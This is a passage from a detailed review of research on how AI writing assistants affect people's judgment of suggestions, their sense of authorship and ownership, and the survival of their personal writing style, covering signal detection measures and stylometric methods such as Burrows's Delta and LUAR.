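| Wrong suggestions rejected | 16 | 4 |
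| Acceptance rate | 80% | 80% |

Suppose Ana and Ben each receive 100 suggestions, 80 of them right, and each accepts 80. Ana's text ends up with four errors and Ben's with sixteen. Ben accepts 80% of the right suggestions and 80% of the wrong ones, so he would do as well accepting four out of five at random. Ana accepts 95% of the right suggestions and 20% of the wrong ones. If she switched to an assistant that was right only half the time and kept accepting right and wrong suggestions at those same rates, her overall acceptance rate would fall to about 58%. A researcher who looked only at the overall rate might think she had become more critical.

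Counting only the errors that people catch is misleading too. Someone who rejects everything catches all 20 errors and loses 80 good suggestions. Signal detection theory, a method for analyzing this kind of judgment, separates the ability to tell right from wrong (sensitivity) from a general readiness to accept (bias). The usual measure of sensitivity is:

> d′ = z(share of right suggestions accepted) − z(share of wrong suggestions accepted)

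Here z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 95% becomes 1.64. Ana accepts 95% of the right suggestions and 20% of the wrong ones, so her d′ is about 2.5, while Ben's is zero. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists an earlier experiment that took this approach, mixing false chatbot answers with correct ones in a difficult quiz and measuring both sensitivity and bias.

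Researchers have to decide what counts as right when a suggestion is about style or argument. A sentence may be true and well written but still not say what the writer wants to say. Planted factual errors are easier to score, which is probably one reason researchers use them.

### Planting errors to see who notices

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested cognitive surrender with puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

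Participants in three experiments solved seven such puzzles, most of them with access to a chatbot running GPT-4o that they could consult freely. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer on others, each with a short explanation. Kyle Orland reports in Ars Technica's *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds* that, across 1,372 people, participants accepted the faulty reasoning 73.2% of the time and overruled it 19.7% of the time.

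That figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because the planted errors were ones that people often make unaided. Someone who had already thought "10 cents" and then saw the chatbot agree would count as having accepted its faulty answer, even though it hadn't changed their mind. But people who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong did become less accurate and more confident, according to a summary in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026).

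PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender* reports that people with higher fluid intelligence, and those who enjoy thinking hard, rejected more of the AI's wrong answers, while people with more trust in technology accepted more of them. Shaw and Nave report that paying participants for correct answers and giving them feedback after each puzzle only partly reduced surrender.

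Marcoccia and colleagues studied an earlier decision, whether to answer a question at all. They asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and always allowed them to decline. The researchers chose questions that their chatbot almost always got wrong. This table gives the share of questions that people declined to answer in four of the five experiments.

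| Experiment | No AI | AI available |
|---|---|---|
| AI answers on request | 36% | 6% |
| Repeat, using wrong answers generated in advance | 44% | 3% |
| AI answers on request, with money at stake | 41% | 8% |
| AI answers shown automatically, with money at stake | 39% | 7% |

The remaining experiment also recorded confidence. With no money at stake, participants were right 28% of the time without AI and 10% of the time with it, yet their average confidence rating rose from about 30 to 76.

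In the versions with money, people gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, so an answer was worth giving only if it was more likely right than wrong. When they could ask the AI and saw a reminder of the stakes before every question, they still answered 92% of the questions and were right only 16% of the time. The money made them a little more careful, as they consulted the AI on an average of 4.5 questions out of six, compared with 5.3 when nothing was at stake.

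Marcoccia and colleagues argue that following the advice can't have been sensible delegation, because the advice was usually wrong. In hindsight it wasn't sensible, but participants didn't know that the researchers had picked questions to make the chatbot fail. When the researchers tried three stronger models, all three failed on the hardest question but often answered the others correctly, so someone used to such models had some reason to trust the answer on the screen. Since hardly any of the suggestions were right, the experiments can't show whether people were bad at telling good advice from bad or just generally ready to follow it. They do show that people become much less willing to admit ignorance once an answer is available.

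Both sets of experiments used quizzes, and an assistant's errors could be easier or harder to catch in writing. Sam knows why the budget report is late and would probably notice an invented reason. But nobody asks Sam to judge each sentence, and an error in a fluent page may be easier to miss than a wrong answer to a puzzle. A writing study could plant changes like the grammar edit that removed "perhaps" from a student's conclusion about self-driving cars, then count how many writers undo them.

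### Designs that make writers question suggestions

Cognitive forcing functions are software features that make people stop before they accept something. Lee and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues in which some people had to wait for the AI's recommendation or interact with it before using it. These people accepted fewer wrong recommendations than people who got simple explanations. But Hugenroth, Danry and Maes (2026) note in *Critical Inker* that users often find such designs harder to work with and like them less. The people who most need the interruption may switch it off if they can.

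An assistant can also present its reasoning as a question. In an earlier experiment by Danry and colleagues, which Hugenroth and colleagues cite, people were better at spotting flawed reasoning when the assistant did this than when it explained its reasoning in statements. *Critical Inker* tries to apply this idea to writing. Once the writer has finished a draft, the tool maps its claims and reasons and looks for weak links. One version marks the flaws and explains them. The other asks how a particular reason supports a particular claim, and adds a reminder to revise only after the writer has identified the problem.

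Only seven people tried the tool in the published pilot, four with the questions and three with the marked flaws. One said the questions "let me think for myself instead of just writing it for me", but Hugenroth and colleagues didn't measure whether anyone's reasoning improved. The tool's feedback is also about the writer's own argument, so using it may not improve anyone's ability to judge an assistant's suggestions. In a separate test on 100 pairs of statements, its verdicts on whether one statement followed from the other were right 87% of the time. If it did equally well on essays, about one verdict in eight would be wrong, so the writer would have to check its verdicts too.

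Bhat and colleagues suggest that autocomplete could show suggestions at the cursor only when the writer's direction is clear, and put new ideas in a sidebar with several alternatives to choose from. This is a sensible inference from their interviews, but they haven't tested it.

There is less evidence on whether people keep questioning suggestions once the software stops prompting them. Hugenroth and colleagues cite research in which conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in misinformation at the time but didn't lastingly improve their ability to recognize it. Dai's training in judging feedback item by item is more encouraging, since those students also improved their drafts more on a final essay without AI. They had learned a procedure they could use anywhere, whereas a compulsory wait ends when people stop using the software that imposes it. But Dai measured improvement between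 drafts, not how many bad suggestions the students caught. Researchers could test this directly by removing the prompts, waiting several weeks, and then giving writers a mix of right and wrong suggestions. If the prompts had taught them to judge suggestions, they would reject more of the wrong ones than writers who had never seen the prompts, without rejecting more of the right ones.

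## Authorship as control over content and as a feeling of ownership

"Authorship" can mean at least three things, so even a writer who engages critically with every suggestion may not be the author of the result in every sense. The first is control over content, which a writer has if they decide what the text says. The second is psychological ownership, the feeling that a text is one's own. The third is leaving a recognizable style in the text, which researchers measure quite differently from the other two.

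### A speech, an article and a set of vows

A minister tells a speechwriter to announce a freeze on rail fares, argues over two drafts, and strikes out a promise the budget can't cover. Although the speechwriter chose nearly every word, the minister decided what the speech commits the government to. Even with that control, the minister may not feel that the speech is their own.

A journalist spends three months investigating a care home. An editor cuts the article by a third and changes "inspectors missed the warnings" to "inspectors ignored the warnings". The journalist probably still feels that the article is theirs, because they did the work and know every fact in it, even though its most serious accusation came from the editor.

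Someone about to get married gives a chatbot a few facts about their partner and asks for vows. They agree with every promise in the reply and could have deleted any of them. At the wedding, they may still feel that they are reading out a greeting card. Or, after rehearsing the vows for a week, they may feel that the words are theirs, although the chatbot's contribution hasn't changed.

Abdulhai and colleagues did some comparing of texts, to see whether writers said what they would have said alone, and some asking of writers how they felt about the text, since neither method can measure both.

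### What 100 writers argued

Abdulhai and colleagues randomly assigned 100 native English speakers in the United States to write an essay on money and happiness, 55 with access to GPT-4o mini and 45 without. They then divided the 55 who could use the LLM into 28 light users and 27 heavy users. Light users had reported that the LLM generated less than 40% of their text, and their chat logs were consistent with this.

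GPT-4o judged whether each essay argued that money leads to happiness, argued that it doesn't, or stayed neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher in relative terms among heavy users than among people without an LLM (p = .017). The size of the rise and the test statistic imply roughly 20 neutral essays from the 27 heavy users (74%) and 20 from the 45 people without an LLM (44%). These reconstructed counts assume that the test compared neutral essays with all others, and they could be off by one or two.

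Heavy users also relied more on statistics and expert opinion, while people without an LLM more often argued from personal experience. In the questionnaire afterward, heavy users rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice than people without an LLM did. Based on the test statistics, these gaps were about 0.5 and 1.4 standard deviations. Yet the two groups were about equally satisfied with their essays and reported about as much struggle in writing them, though with groups of this size the study could easily have missed a modest difference. Light users answered every question much as people without an LLM did.

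Random assignment determined who could use the LLM, but the writers decided whether to use it heavily. Abdulhai and colleagues explain on the project's website that they split the group because many people chose not to use the LLM. Separating people who used the tool from people who ignored it makes the results easier to interpret in one way, but these two groups were not randomly assigned.

Suppose the LLM changed nobody's position. If 20 of the 45 people without access to it had no firm view about money, about 24 of the 55 people with access should have had none either. Such people may be quicker to let a chatbot write the essay. If 20 of those 24 became heavy users, then 20 of the 27 heavy users' essays would be neutral even though the LLM had changed nobody's position. Comparing all 55 people with the other 45 would avoid this problem. But it would mix heavy users with people who barely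 used the LLM, so a study would probably need far more than 100 people to detect the effect.

Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that the LLM-written essays fail to convey what users really think. Showing this would have required knowing users' views on money beforehand, but the first questionnaire asked about AI and writing habits, not money. Some neutral essays are sincere. For example, one light user pasted in a draft that already answered "it may depend" and asked only how to make it clearer.

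The loss of voice is easier to attribute to the LLM. People who dislike writing might feel distant from anything they write, but that probably doesn't explain such a large gap.

### The same 86 essays, revised by students and by LLMs

Writers' choices can't distort the second study in this way, because every LLM revised every essay. The 86 students who wrote about self-driving cars in 2021 had received an expert's comments and revised their drafts themselves. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the first drafts and the same comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, so they could compare each LLM's revision with the student's own.

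To measure change in meaning, they used sentence embeddings. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, and it has learned to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. With only two numbers per text, a draft might sit at (0.2, 0.5), the student's revision at (0.3, 0.5) and the LLM's revision at (0.5, 0.1). The change is the distance from the draft:

> student: √(0.1² + 0²) = 0.1
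>
> LLM: √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5

The LLMs' general revisions moved the essays much further than the students' real revisions did, and mostly in the same direction, while the students' revisions went in various directions. One student had listed four objections to self-driving cars before concluding in their favor. GPT-5 mini kept the conclusion but reduced the objections to a clause about imperfect technology that needs development and regulation.

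Grammar-only editing is the most troubling case, because people who ask for it presumably want to keep their meaning. One such edit removed "perhaps" from a student's conclusion. But the appendix suggests that the expert's comments caused much of the change. Grammar edits by Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini produced shifts of 0.033 and 0.042 with those comments in the prompt, but only 0.012 and 0.013 without them. The comments covered claims and evidence as well as wording, so they conflicted with the instruction to revise for grammar.

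Abdulhai and colleagues describe their "minimal edits" condition as making only necessary corrections, but the prompt told the LLM to rewrite the essay and keep to a similar word count. Without expert comments, these rewrites moved the essays five to nine times as far as grammar edits did, as measured with a second embedding model. People who ask only for grammar corrections will therefore usually get back something close to what they wrote, but those who ask for a rewrite of similar length probably won't.

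The distance between the embeddings of two drafts is a rough measure of control over content. Deleting "perhaps" turns a tentative conclusion into a firm one but may barely change a long essay's embedding, while a more formal paraphrase may change it noticeably without altering any claim. Embedding distance measures how much the essay changed overall, but only the author can say whether the changes were welcome.

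### Peer reviews

Conference reviewers have professional reasons to care about the content of their reviews. Abdulhai and colleagues studied reviews for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. Pangram, a tool that detects AI-written text, had classified 21% of the conference's roughly 75,000 reviews as LLM-generated. The researchers selected about 9,000 papers on LLMs that had one review classified as fully human and another as fully LLM-written. An LLM then labeled up to three strengths and three weaknesses in each review.

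| Point raised in the review | Human reviews | LLM reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity as a strength | 17% | 12% |
| Clarity as a weakness | 14% | 6% |
| Reproducibility as a strength | 2% | 4% |
| Scalability as a weakness | 3% | 7% |

The LLM reviews also gave slightly higher scores, averaging 4.43 on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with 4.13 for the human reviews. The paper's abstract reports a difference of a full point, but these averages are 0.3 apart.

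Comparing two reviews of the same paper rules out differences between papers as an explanation for the results, but not differences between reviewers. A reviewer who has an LLM write the review may be busier, less expert or less interested than one who writes it themselves, and might have given a different score and paid less attention to clarity anyway. Some reviewers may also have decided on the score and the main criticisms themselves, then had an LLM write them up, in which case they kept much of their control over the content.

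The classifications are also uncertain. Pangram can misclassify a formulaic human review as LLM-written, and the LLM that labeled the strengths and weaknesses may detect a point more readily when another LLM has phrased it. A conference could learn more by asking each reviewer to record their own verdict on every assigned paper, then use an LLM for only some of those papers, chosen at random.

### Measuring a feeling

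*From AI dependence to reflective collaboration* (Li, Xian and Du, 2026) applies a theory of psychological ownership to students. In this theory, people come to feel that something is theirs by controlling it, by knowing it intimately, and by putting time, effort or part of their identity into it. The journalist with the care-home story knows it intimately and has put a lot into it, which may be why the feeling of ownership survives the editor's changes.

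*Vibe Interventions* (2026) distinguishes ownership from a sense of agency, the feeling of controlling one's actions. Someone who has a chatbot write their vows may feel in full control of the conversation and still not feel that the vows are theirs.

Researchers usually measure ownership with a short questionnaire. *Who Owns the Text?* (Zhang, Bu and Dhillon, 2026) averages four ratings, each from 1 to 7, for personal ownership, responsibility, personal connection and emotional connection. An average like this can hide large differences between the ratings. A manager who signs an AI-drafted safety notice might give a 7 for responsibility and a 1 for emotional connection, and end up with about the same average as someone who gives middling ratings to all four.

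Other studies use a single question, such as "To whom should this text belong?", answered on a scale from "me" to "AI". Writers can only divide ownership between themselves and the tool on this scale, although they might feel that the text belongs to neither. The word "should" also invites writers to judge who ought in fairness to own the text, which may differ from who they feel owns it.

### Signing someone else's postcard

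Draxler, Werner and colleagues raised that question in *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (2023). They ran their first experiment in July 2022, before ChatGPT's release. Thirty people each produced four postcards from an imaginary trip to New York. They wrote one themselves, changed up to 30 words in another that GPT-3 had written, chose a third from three GPT-3 versions, and had no say in the fourth. They then posted the cards on a website and filled in the author's name however they liked.

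Participants thought that all three kinds of AI postcard belonged more to the AI than the postcard they had written themselves did. Yet for each kind, only six or seven of the 30 named the AI as an author, and most put just their own name. Draxler and colleagues call this the AI ghostwriter effect, in which people present themselves as the author of a text they don't feel they own.

The effect was much weaker in their second experiment, with 96 new participants. Each posted two ready-made cards, believing that an AI had written one and a person called Sasha had written the other. This time they chose the author from a menu that included the AI, and 71 credited it. Many people in the first experiment may not have thought of typing "AI" into an empty box, or known that they could, so people who sign AI-written text aren't necessarily trying to take credit for it.

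Of the 96 people, 79 credited the human ghostwriter, slightly more than the 71 who credited the AI. Draxler and colleagues conclude that people credit humans more readily than AI, but their statistics support this less firmly than they suggest. They report a value of 31.92 from McNemar's test, which compares paired answers, but the highest value these counts allow is 8.

In the second experiment, how far people thought the text belonged to the AI correlated only weakly with whether they credited the AI (0.24). Writing postcards from an imaginary trip is also a low-stakes test, and people might sign a job application or a love letter differently.

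### Ownership and confidence by type of help

In most of the more recent studies, people felt less ownership when AI wrote some of the text. Zhang and colleagues had 176 people write an email without AI, a proposal with one-sentence LLM suggestions on request, and a cover letter with similar suggestions from an LLM writing coach called Emma. Ownership was 1.03 points lower on the seven-point scale for the proposal than for the email, and 0.85 points lower for the cover letter. About 30% of the final text in each assisted task came from the AI. But each kind of help came with a different kind of document, so some of the difference may reflect how people feel about proposals and cover letters.

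The comparison between two versions of the assistant is more reliable. Half the participants provided a sample of their writing, and the assistant imitated its style. These participants scored 0.43 points higher on ownership than the others, and the AI's share of their text was about five percentage points larger. A tool that imitates the writer's style can therefore strengthen the feeling of ownership while the writer contributes less. Draxler and colleagues found no such increase in ownership from training GPT-3 on participants' writing, but they had only 15 people in each group.

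How people use AI also affects their sense of ownership. Penn State describes an experiment in which people did a writing task manually, in active collaboration with AI, or by copying and pasting its answers, and then did another task without AI. HR Dive reports that the experiment had 270 professionals as participants and that copying lowered their sense of ownership by 20% and both confidence and a sense of meaningful work by 10%, compared with working manually. Those who copied also enjoyed the task more and were more satisfied with the result. Like Abdulhai and colleagues' heavy users, they could like a text without feeling that it was theirs.

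*Exploring the Effects of Generative AI Assistance on Writing Self-efficacy* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is a pilot study of writing confidence in which 13 Korean undergraduates each wrote two essays. After each one, they used a scale from 0 to 100 to rate statements about how well they had managed it.

| Help from ChatGPT | People | Average confidence | Change from first to second essay |
|---|---|---|---|
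| Ideas and text | 4 | 82.2 | +0.5 |
| Ideas only | 2 | 80.1 | +11.1 |
| Text only | 5 | 76.6 | −5.7 |
| None | 2 | 61.8 | +1.3 |

These groups are far too small to support a ranking of the kinds of help. One of the two people without AI usually wrote with it and gave very low ratings, which pulled down the group's average. More usefully, several people who had help with both ideas and text were highly confident but felt little attachment to their essays. They were rating work they had done with ChatGPT, so their answers are weak evidence of how confident they would feel without it.

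In a conference poster, *Beyond Performance*, Lopez-Rodriguez, Alakbarli and colleagues (2026) also report lower ownership with AI among 408 participants, with a smaller effect among people who liked their jobs. Kares and colleagues followed 18 psychology graduate students for 13 weeks and found that the students felt less control and responsibility when they used ChatGPT, even though they were being trained to use it. Li and colleagues interviewed 50 students at Chinese universities, who described keeping a sense of ownership when they planned first, judged the AI's suggestions, revised them in their own voice and could explain their final decisions. The interviews help explain the pattern, but they can't show that planning caused the sense of ownership.

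### Whether choosing and approving is enough

Many people would say that someone who tells an AI assistant what to write, picks the best version and approves it is the author in every way that matters. When an executive signs an offer letter drafted by a human assistant, nobody thinks the assistant made the offer. Several participants in Draxler and colleagues' study took this view. One called the AI "just a tool to say what the writer wants to say", and another compared it to Microsoft Word, which nobody credits.

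The reply is right about responsibility, but a person can be responsible for a decision they didn't make. Whoever signs the letter has to honor the offer, whether or not they read it carefully. Similarly, the student who approves a grammar edit without noticing that it removed "perhaps" must answer for a conclusion they didn't reach.

Approving a draft gives people more control when they already have a view to compare it with. The minister had a position before the speechwriter started and caught a promise that didn't fit it. Someone who asks for an essay on whether money brings happiness, with no view of their own, has nothing to compare the draft with. Choosing from several drafts may not add much control. In the postcard experiment, people who could change 30 words felt more in control than people who received one version, but the test detected no such increase among people who chose from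 three versions.

Medical journals have a stricter standard. According to Draxler and colleagues' summary of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors criteria, an author must contribute substantially to the conception or analysis, draft the work or revise it critically, approve the final version, and take responsibility for all of it. Someone who directs an assistant closely and rewrites its weak passages could meet the first two requirements, but someone who only approves the result could not.

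*Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025) reports that giving more detailed direction can also strengthen the feeling of ownership. But imitating a writer's style can strengthen it too, so the feeling is poor evidence of control. Writers can check their control better by noting their main claims before seeing a draft, then seeing which of those claims remain and which new ones they can defend.

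Even full control over the content may not be enough for the wedding vows. The partner may still mind that the speaker didn't look for the words, even if the speaker specified every promise. One participant in the postcard experiment expected people to be offended on learning that the sender couldn't be bothered to write. Few people would be offended by an AI-written email moving a budget report to Tuesday, provided the reason it gives for the delay is true.

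## Authorship as a recognizable style

Dana might recognize an unsigned email from Sam by its short sentences and frequent use of "but". Authorship here means having a recognizable style, whether or not Sam chose the content or feels attached to it. Researchers study it through stylometry, the statistical measurement of writing style, and use the measurements to identify who wrote a text, a task called authorship attribution. They have recently begun to test how much of a writer's style remains after an AI assistant rewrites the text.

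### Small words, punctuation and sentence length

An idiolect is the set of language habits that distinguishes one writer from others. Small, repeated choices make up a good part of it. For example, "The figures were late, but we can finish by Tuesday" means much the same as "Although the figures were late, we can finish by Tuesday", and a writer who prefers one pattern will tend to keep using it.

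Function words, such as "the", "of", "but" and "although", hold sentences together. They suit stylometry because they appear whatever the subject is, and are so common that even a modest sample gives a fairly stable rate. Writers also rarely think about them. *Z-Scores for Stylometry*, a teaching guide, describes them as hard for an author to control deliberately. Punctuation has similar advantages, since most people don't keep track of how many commas they use.

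*Authorship identification under domain shift* (Wang, 2023) surveys the evidence that these habits identify people. In one experiment, eight Dutch literature students each wrote nine texts on set topics. A program choosing between two possible authors was right 81.5% of the time using the rates of 60 function words, and 88.1% of the time using 50 function words and eight punctuation marks. In another study, of forty British newspaper columnists, adding punctuation to a list of common words raised accuracy from 45% to 61%.

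Sentence length is a weaker clue to authorship because it reduces a whole text to one number and varies with the topic. Wang describes a study of two Greek journalists in which one wrote longer sentences about culture and the other about politics. Sentence length is still useful alongside other measures.

Function words also vary with topic. In the same Greek articles, the rates of four out of ten common function words depended significantly on the subject. The researchers then kept only the 22 measures that seemed unaffected by topic. A program using these could no longer tell culture from politics, but it still identified the journalist 93% of the time, down from 96% with all the measures.

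Linguists disagree about what that signal is. Jack Grieve, whose argument Wang summarizes, compared two columnists on the same newspaper and found that their function words differed largely because one mostly told stories while the other mostly explained. On this view, stylometry detects people's preferences for slightly different kinds of writing, and there may be no deeper personal grammar. Asking an AI assistant to make an email "more professional" is a request for a different kind of writing, so it is likely to change the features that identify the sender.

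### Burrows's Delta with three words

The best-known way of comparing two texts by their common words is Delta, which John Burrows introduced in 2002. *A Mathematical Explanation of Burrows's Delta* quotes the definition, which has two steps. The researcher first standardizes each word's rate by comparing it with a collection of texts:

> z = (rate in this text − average rate in the collection) ÷ standard deviation in the collection

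Delta is then the average absolute difference between the two texts' z-scores:

> Delta = average of |z in text A − z in text B| across all the words

Suppose either Sam or Dana left a long unsigned note in the office. This invented table gives each word's rate per 1,000 words, with the z-score in brackets.

| Word | Average in the collection | Standard deviation | Unsigned note | Sam | Dana |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
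| the | 50 | 10 | 40 (−1.0) | 45 (−0.5) | 55 (+0.5) |
| but | 5 | 2 | 8 (+1.5) | 7 (+1.0) | 4 (−0.5) |
| which | 4 | 1 | 3 (−1.0) | 4.5 (+0.5) | 5 (+1.0) |

The differences between the note's z-scores and each person's give:

> Sam: (0.5 + 0.5 + 1.5) ÷ 3 = 0.83
>
> Dana: (1.5 + 2.0 + 2.0) ÷ 3 = 1.83

Sam's usual writing has the lower Delta from the note, so Sam is the more likely author by this measure. Standardizing the word rates keeps "the" from dominating the comparison. The note and Dana's writing differ by 15 in their raw rates for "the" and by only 2 for "which", but writers vary so little in their use of "which" that the gap of 2 is more unusual.

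Delta would also point to Sam if a third colleague had written the note, because it only ranks the people on the list. Three words are also far too few in practice, since most versions of Delta work best with 1,000 to 2,000 of the most frequent words, according to Wang. Evert, Proisl and colleagues (2017) found in *Understanding and explaining Delta measures for authorship attribution* that the useful information lies in the pattern of deviations across the frequent words, not in their size or in a few particular words. Sam could therefore stop using "but" and remain identifiable. An assistant that rephrases every sentence is a bigger threat to the pattern because it changes hundreds of these words at once.

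Delta also needs a lot of text. One study that Wang cites put the minimum for English novels at about 5,000 words, while Sam's email about the budget report has three dozen words. For short messages, researchers more often count sequences of two to four characters, such as "ing" or a comma followed by a space, or use a learned style embedding.

### How topic misleads a style embedding

A style embedding is meant to give similar lists of numbers to texts by the same person, whatever they are about, whereas the sentence embeddings in Abdulhai and colleagues' study compare meanings. Most of the research on AI rewriting uses a style embedding from 2021 called LUAR (Learning Universal Authorship Representations). Its developers trained it on writing by known authors so that two samples by one person end up close together and samples by different people end up further apart.

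Training doesn't specify which features count as style, so the model can use anything that distinguishes the authors, including topic. If one person always posts about baking and another about football, the word "oven" tells them apart very well. Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen (2022), in *Same Author or Just Same Topic?*, tested for this problem using pairs of texts by different people from the same online conversation, where topic reveals little about who wrote each text.

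Wegmann and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen same-author pair as more similar than a randomly chosen different-author pair. A perfect model would score 1, and guessing would score 0.5. A model trained without any control for topic scored 0.79 when the different-author pairs came from anywhere, but only 0.58 when they came from the same conversation. Much of its apparent ability to recognize style therefore came from differences in topic. They found that training on pairs from the same conversation produced embeddings that represented style more independently of content.

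LUAR appears to measure both style and content, but style more. *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?* (2023) attributes the success of this type of model largely to sensitivity to style, but warns that it may be impossible to separate style completely from content. In *Latent Space Interpretation for Stylistic Analysis and Explainable Authorship Attribution* (2024), distances between authors in a version of LUAR tracked differences in topic fairly closely and differences in style somewhat more closely. Newer systems, such as the one in *Explainable Disentangled Representation Learning for Generalizable Authorship Attribution* (2026), are designed to separate the two by using a different component for each.

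### The Idiolect Erasure Rate

Malik and Awan (2026), in *The Assistant Erased You*, asked whether a program that knows how people write can still identify them after an AI assistant has rewritten their messages. They call the loss the Idiolect Erasure Rate:

> Idiolect Erasure Rate = attribution accuracy before AI rewriting − attribution accuracy after it

The researchers used three collections of text from before generative AI. For each author, they gave LUAR some original messages to build a profile and kept others for testing. LUAR then matched each test message to the nearest profile, once in its original form and once after an LLM had rewritten it for clarity and professionalism.

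For personal blogs, they tested 200 messages by 50 authors. LUAR identified the author of 81.5% of the originals and 15.0% of the rewritten versions:

> 0.815 − 0.150 = 0.665, a loss of 66.5 percentage points

The number of correctly attributed messages fell from 163 to 30. Guessing would get about four right, so the rewriting left only a slight trace of the author.

The table shows this result beside those for workplace email and news. The last column comes from a simpler program that counts words and short character sequences.

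| Collection | Authors | LUAR, originals | LUAR, rewritten | Loss with LUAR | Loss with word and character counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blogs | 50 | 81.5% | 15.0% | 66.5 points | 38.5 points |
| Email | 20 | 71.3% | 18.8% | 52.5 points | 28.7 points |
| News | 25 | 71.0% | 70.0% | 1.0 point | 10.0 points |

Each journalist in the collection covered a fixed subject, so LUAR could still identify them by topic. The news result therefore does not mean that journalists' styles are harder to erase. When Malik and Awan used only function words, attribution fell substantially for news as well. A low erasure rate can mean either that the assistant preserved the style or that the program never relied on style.

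Part of the accuracy on email came from people signing their messages. Removing names and quoted text reduced LUAR's accuracy on the originals from 71% to 58%, but rewriting still lowered accuracy by about 39 points.

Lighter editing did much less damage. When the LLM was told to correct only grammar and spelling, the word-and-character program lost 5.0 points on blogs and 3.7 on email, though the email loss could be due to chance. LUAR lost 15 points on blogs after editing by an older kind of grammar corrector that doesn't generate new text. Asking the LLM to improve the writing while preserving the author's voice helped keep the surface features that the word-and-character program counts, but LUAR still lost most of its ability to identify the authors.

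Malik and Awan's main model was Qwen2.5-1.5B, which is tiny by current standards. Because a model that small might flatten everyone's prose, they repeated the heavy rewriting with two commercial models. LUAR lost 58.5 points on blogs with GPT-4o-mini and 60.5 with Gemini Flash, and between 52 and 54 points on email with either. The large losses were not due to the small model, although all of these assistants are now old.

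The program also worked from a closed list, and every test message came from one of the 20 to 50 people on it. Real attribution is harder because the writer may not be on the list, so 81.5% is an optimistic starting point. The rate is specific to one combination of assistant, instruction, program and collection, so 66.5 points is not a general measure of how much style AI removes.

A failed match also doesn't prove that nothing personal is left. LUAR's profiles came from unassisted writing, and a program that had learned from each person's AI-rewritten messages might find habits that survive in an altered form. When Malik and Awan pooled several rewritten messages by each of 20 bloggers, accuracy levelled off near 50%, compared with 5% for guessing. With eight original messages per person, it reached 100%. The surviving signal could be style or favorite subjects. Malik and Awan also didn't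 test human readers, and Dana may recognize Sam from a joke that LUAR can't understand.

### Three models and 300 personal stories

An erasure rate shows that a program can no longer recognize a writer, but not what the assistant changed. *Voice Under Revision* (Van Nuenen, 2026) measured the changes directly, using 300 first-person stories from sources including Reddit posts and transcribed oral histories. The stories averaged 244 words. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each rewrote every story under three different instructions: improve it while preserving its meaning, simply rewrite it, and improve it while preserving the author's voice and emotional tone.

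Van Nuenen then compared each rewrite with its original on 13 markers of style. With the plain request to improve the story, all three models moved the average of every marker in the same direction. These are some of the changes, averaged across the models:

| Marker | Change after rewriting |
|---|---|
| Contractions such as "can't" | −31% |
| First-person pronouns | −9% |
| Share of words that are function words | −8% |
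| Average word length | +9% |
| Commas | +67% |
| Dashes | +326% |

The figure for dashes looks dramatic because the stories started with few, but the share of stories with at least one dash rose from 26% to 72%. In one story about a breakup, "I can't stop crying" became "I cannot stop crying", which means the same thing but which few people in that state would write.

Several of the thirteen markers measure nearly the same thing, which makes it less remarkable that they all moved together. Four of them, for example, track how varied the vocabulary or character patterns are, and a text that scores higher on one will usually score higher on the others. The agreement between models from three companies is more informative, as is the finding that the neutral instruction changed the stories about as much as the request for improvement did. The models evidently tidy a text even when the prompt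 doesn't suggest that anything is wrong with it.

The amount of change depended on the model and the original text. The average marker moved by 0.60 standard deviations with GPT-5.4, 1.29 with Claude and 1.45 with Gemini. GPT-5.4 cut contractions in the transcribed speech but slightly increased them in a set of more formal written recollections, which suggests that it was moving both toward a common middle.

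Asking the models to preserve the author's voice reduced the average change by 32%, from 1.11 standard deviations to 0.76, but most markers still moved in the same direction. The request worked better on what the models tend to add than on what they tend to remove. It roughly halved the increases in emotional words and word length, but reduced the loss of first-person pronouns and function words by only about 10% to 15%. This may frustrate writers who want to keep sounding like themselves, because missing instances of "I" and "but" are harder to spot and fix than extra adjectives.

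The request backfired in one case, where Claude's rewrites were less varied as a group when the instruction mentioned voice than when it didn't. Van Nuenen gives the example of a plainly told story about messaging a stranger online, to which Claude added "Something inside me shifted," in a voice that wasn't the author's.

Van Nuenen also checked whether each rewrite was closer in style to its own original than to the other 299 stories. After the plain request for improvement, this was true of 14.3% of GPT-5.4's rewrites, 1.7% of Claude's and 1.0% of Gemini's, against 0.3% by chance. These figures aren't comparable with LUAR's results on blogs, because each rewrite was matched to a single short story rather than to a profile built from dozens of posts. The study had no human editors for comparison, so it can't show whether a professional asked to improve the same stories would have kept more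 of the original style.

### Editing an AI draft into one's own voice

People can edit a draft that doesn't sound like them. Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, tested how well this works with 81 people on tasks where personal style matters, such as wedding vows and apology letters. Participants planned the details of every text themselves and wrote two of the texts alone. For the others, OpenAI's o4-mini turned their details into a draft, which they edited for at least two minutes to reflect their own style.

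Some edits were very personal. One participant changed "behavior" to "behaviour" in an apology to a friend and admitted to "causing a bit of a scene in the restaurant to put it mildly!" Others replaced "assistance" with "help" or cut a flowery phrase about generosity. The participant with the wedding vows changed "every quiet moment" to "every quiet and loud moments" and kept nearly everything else.

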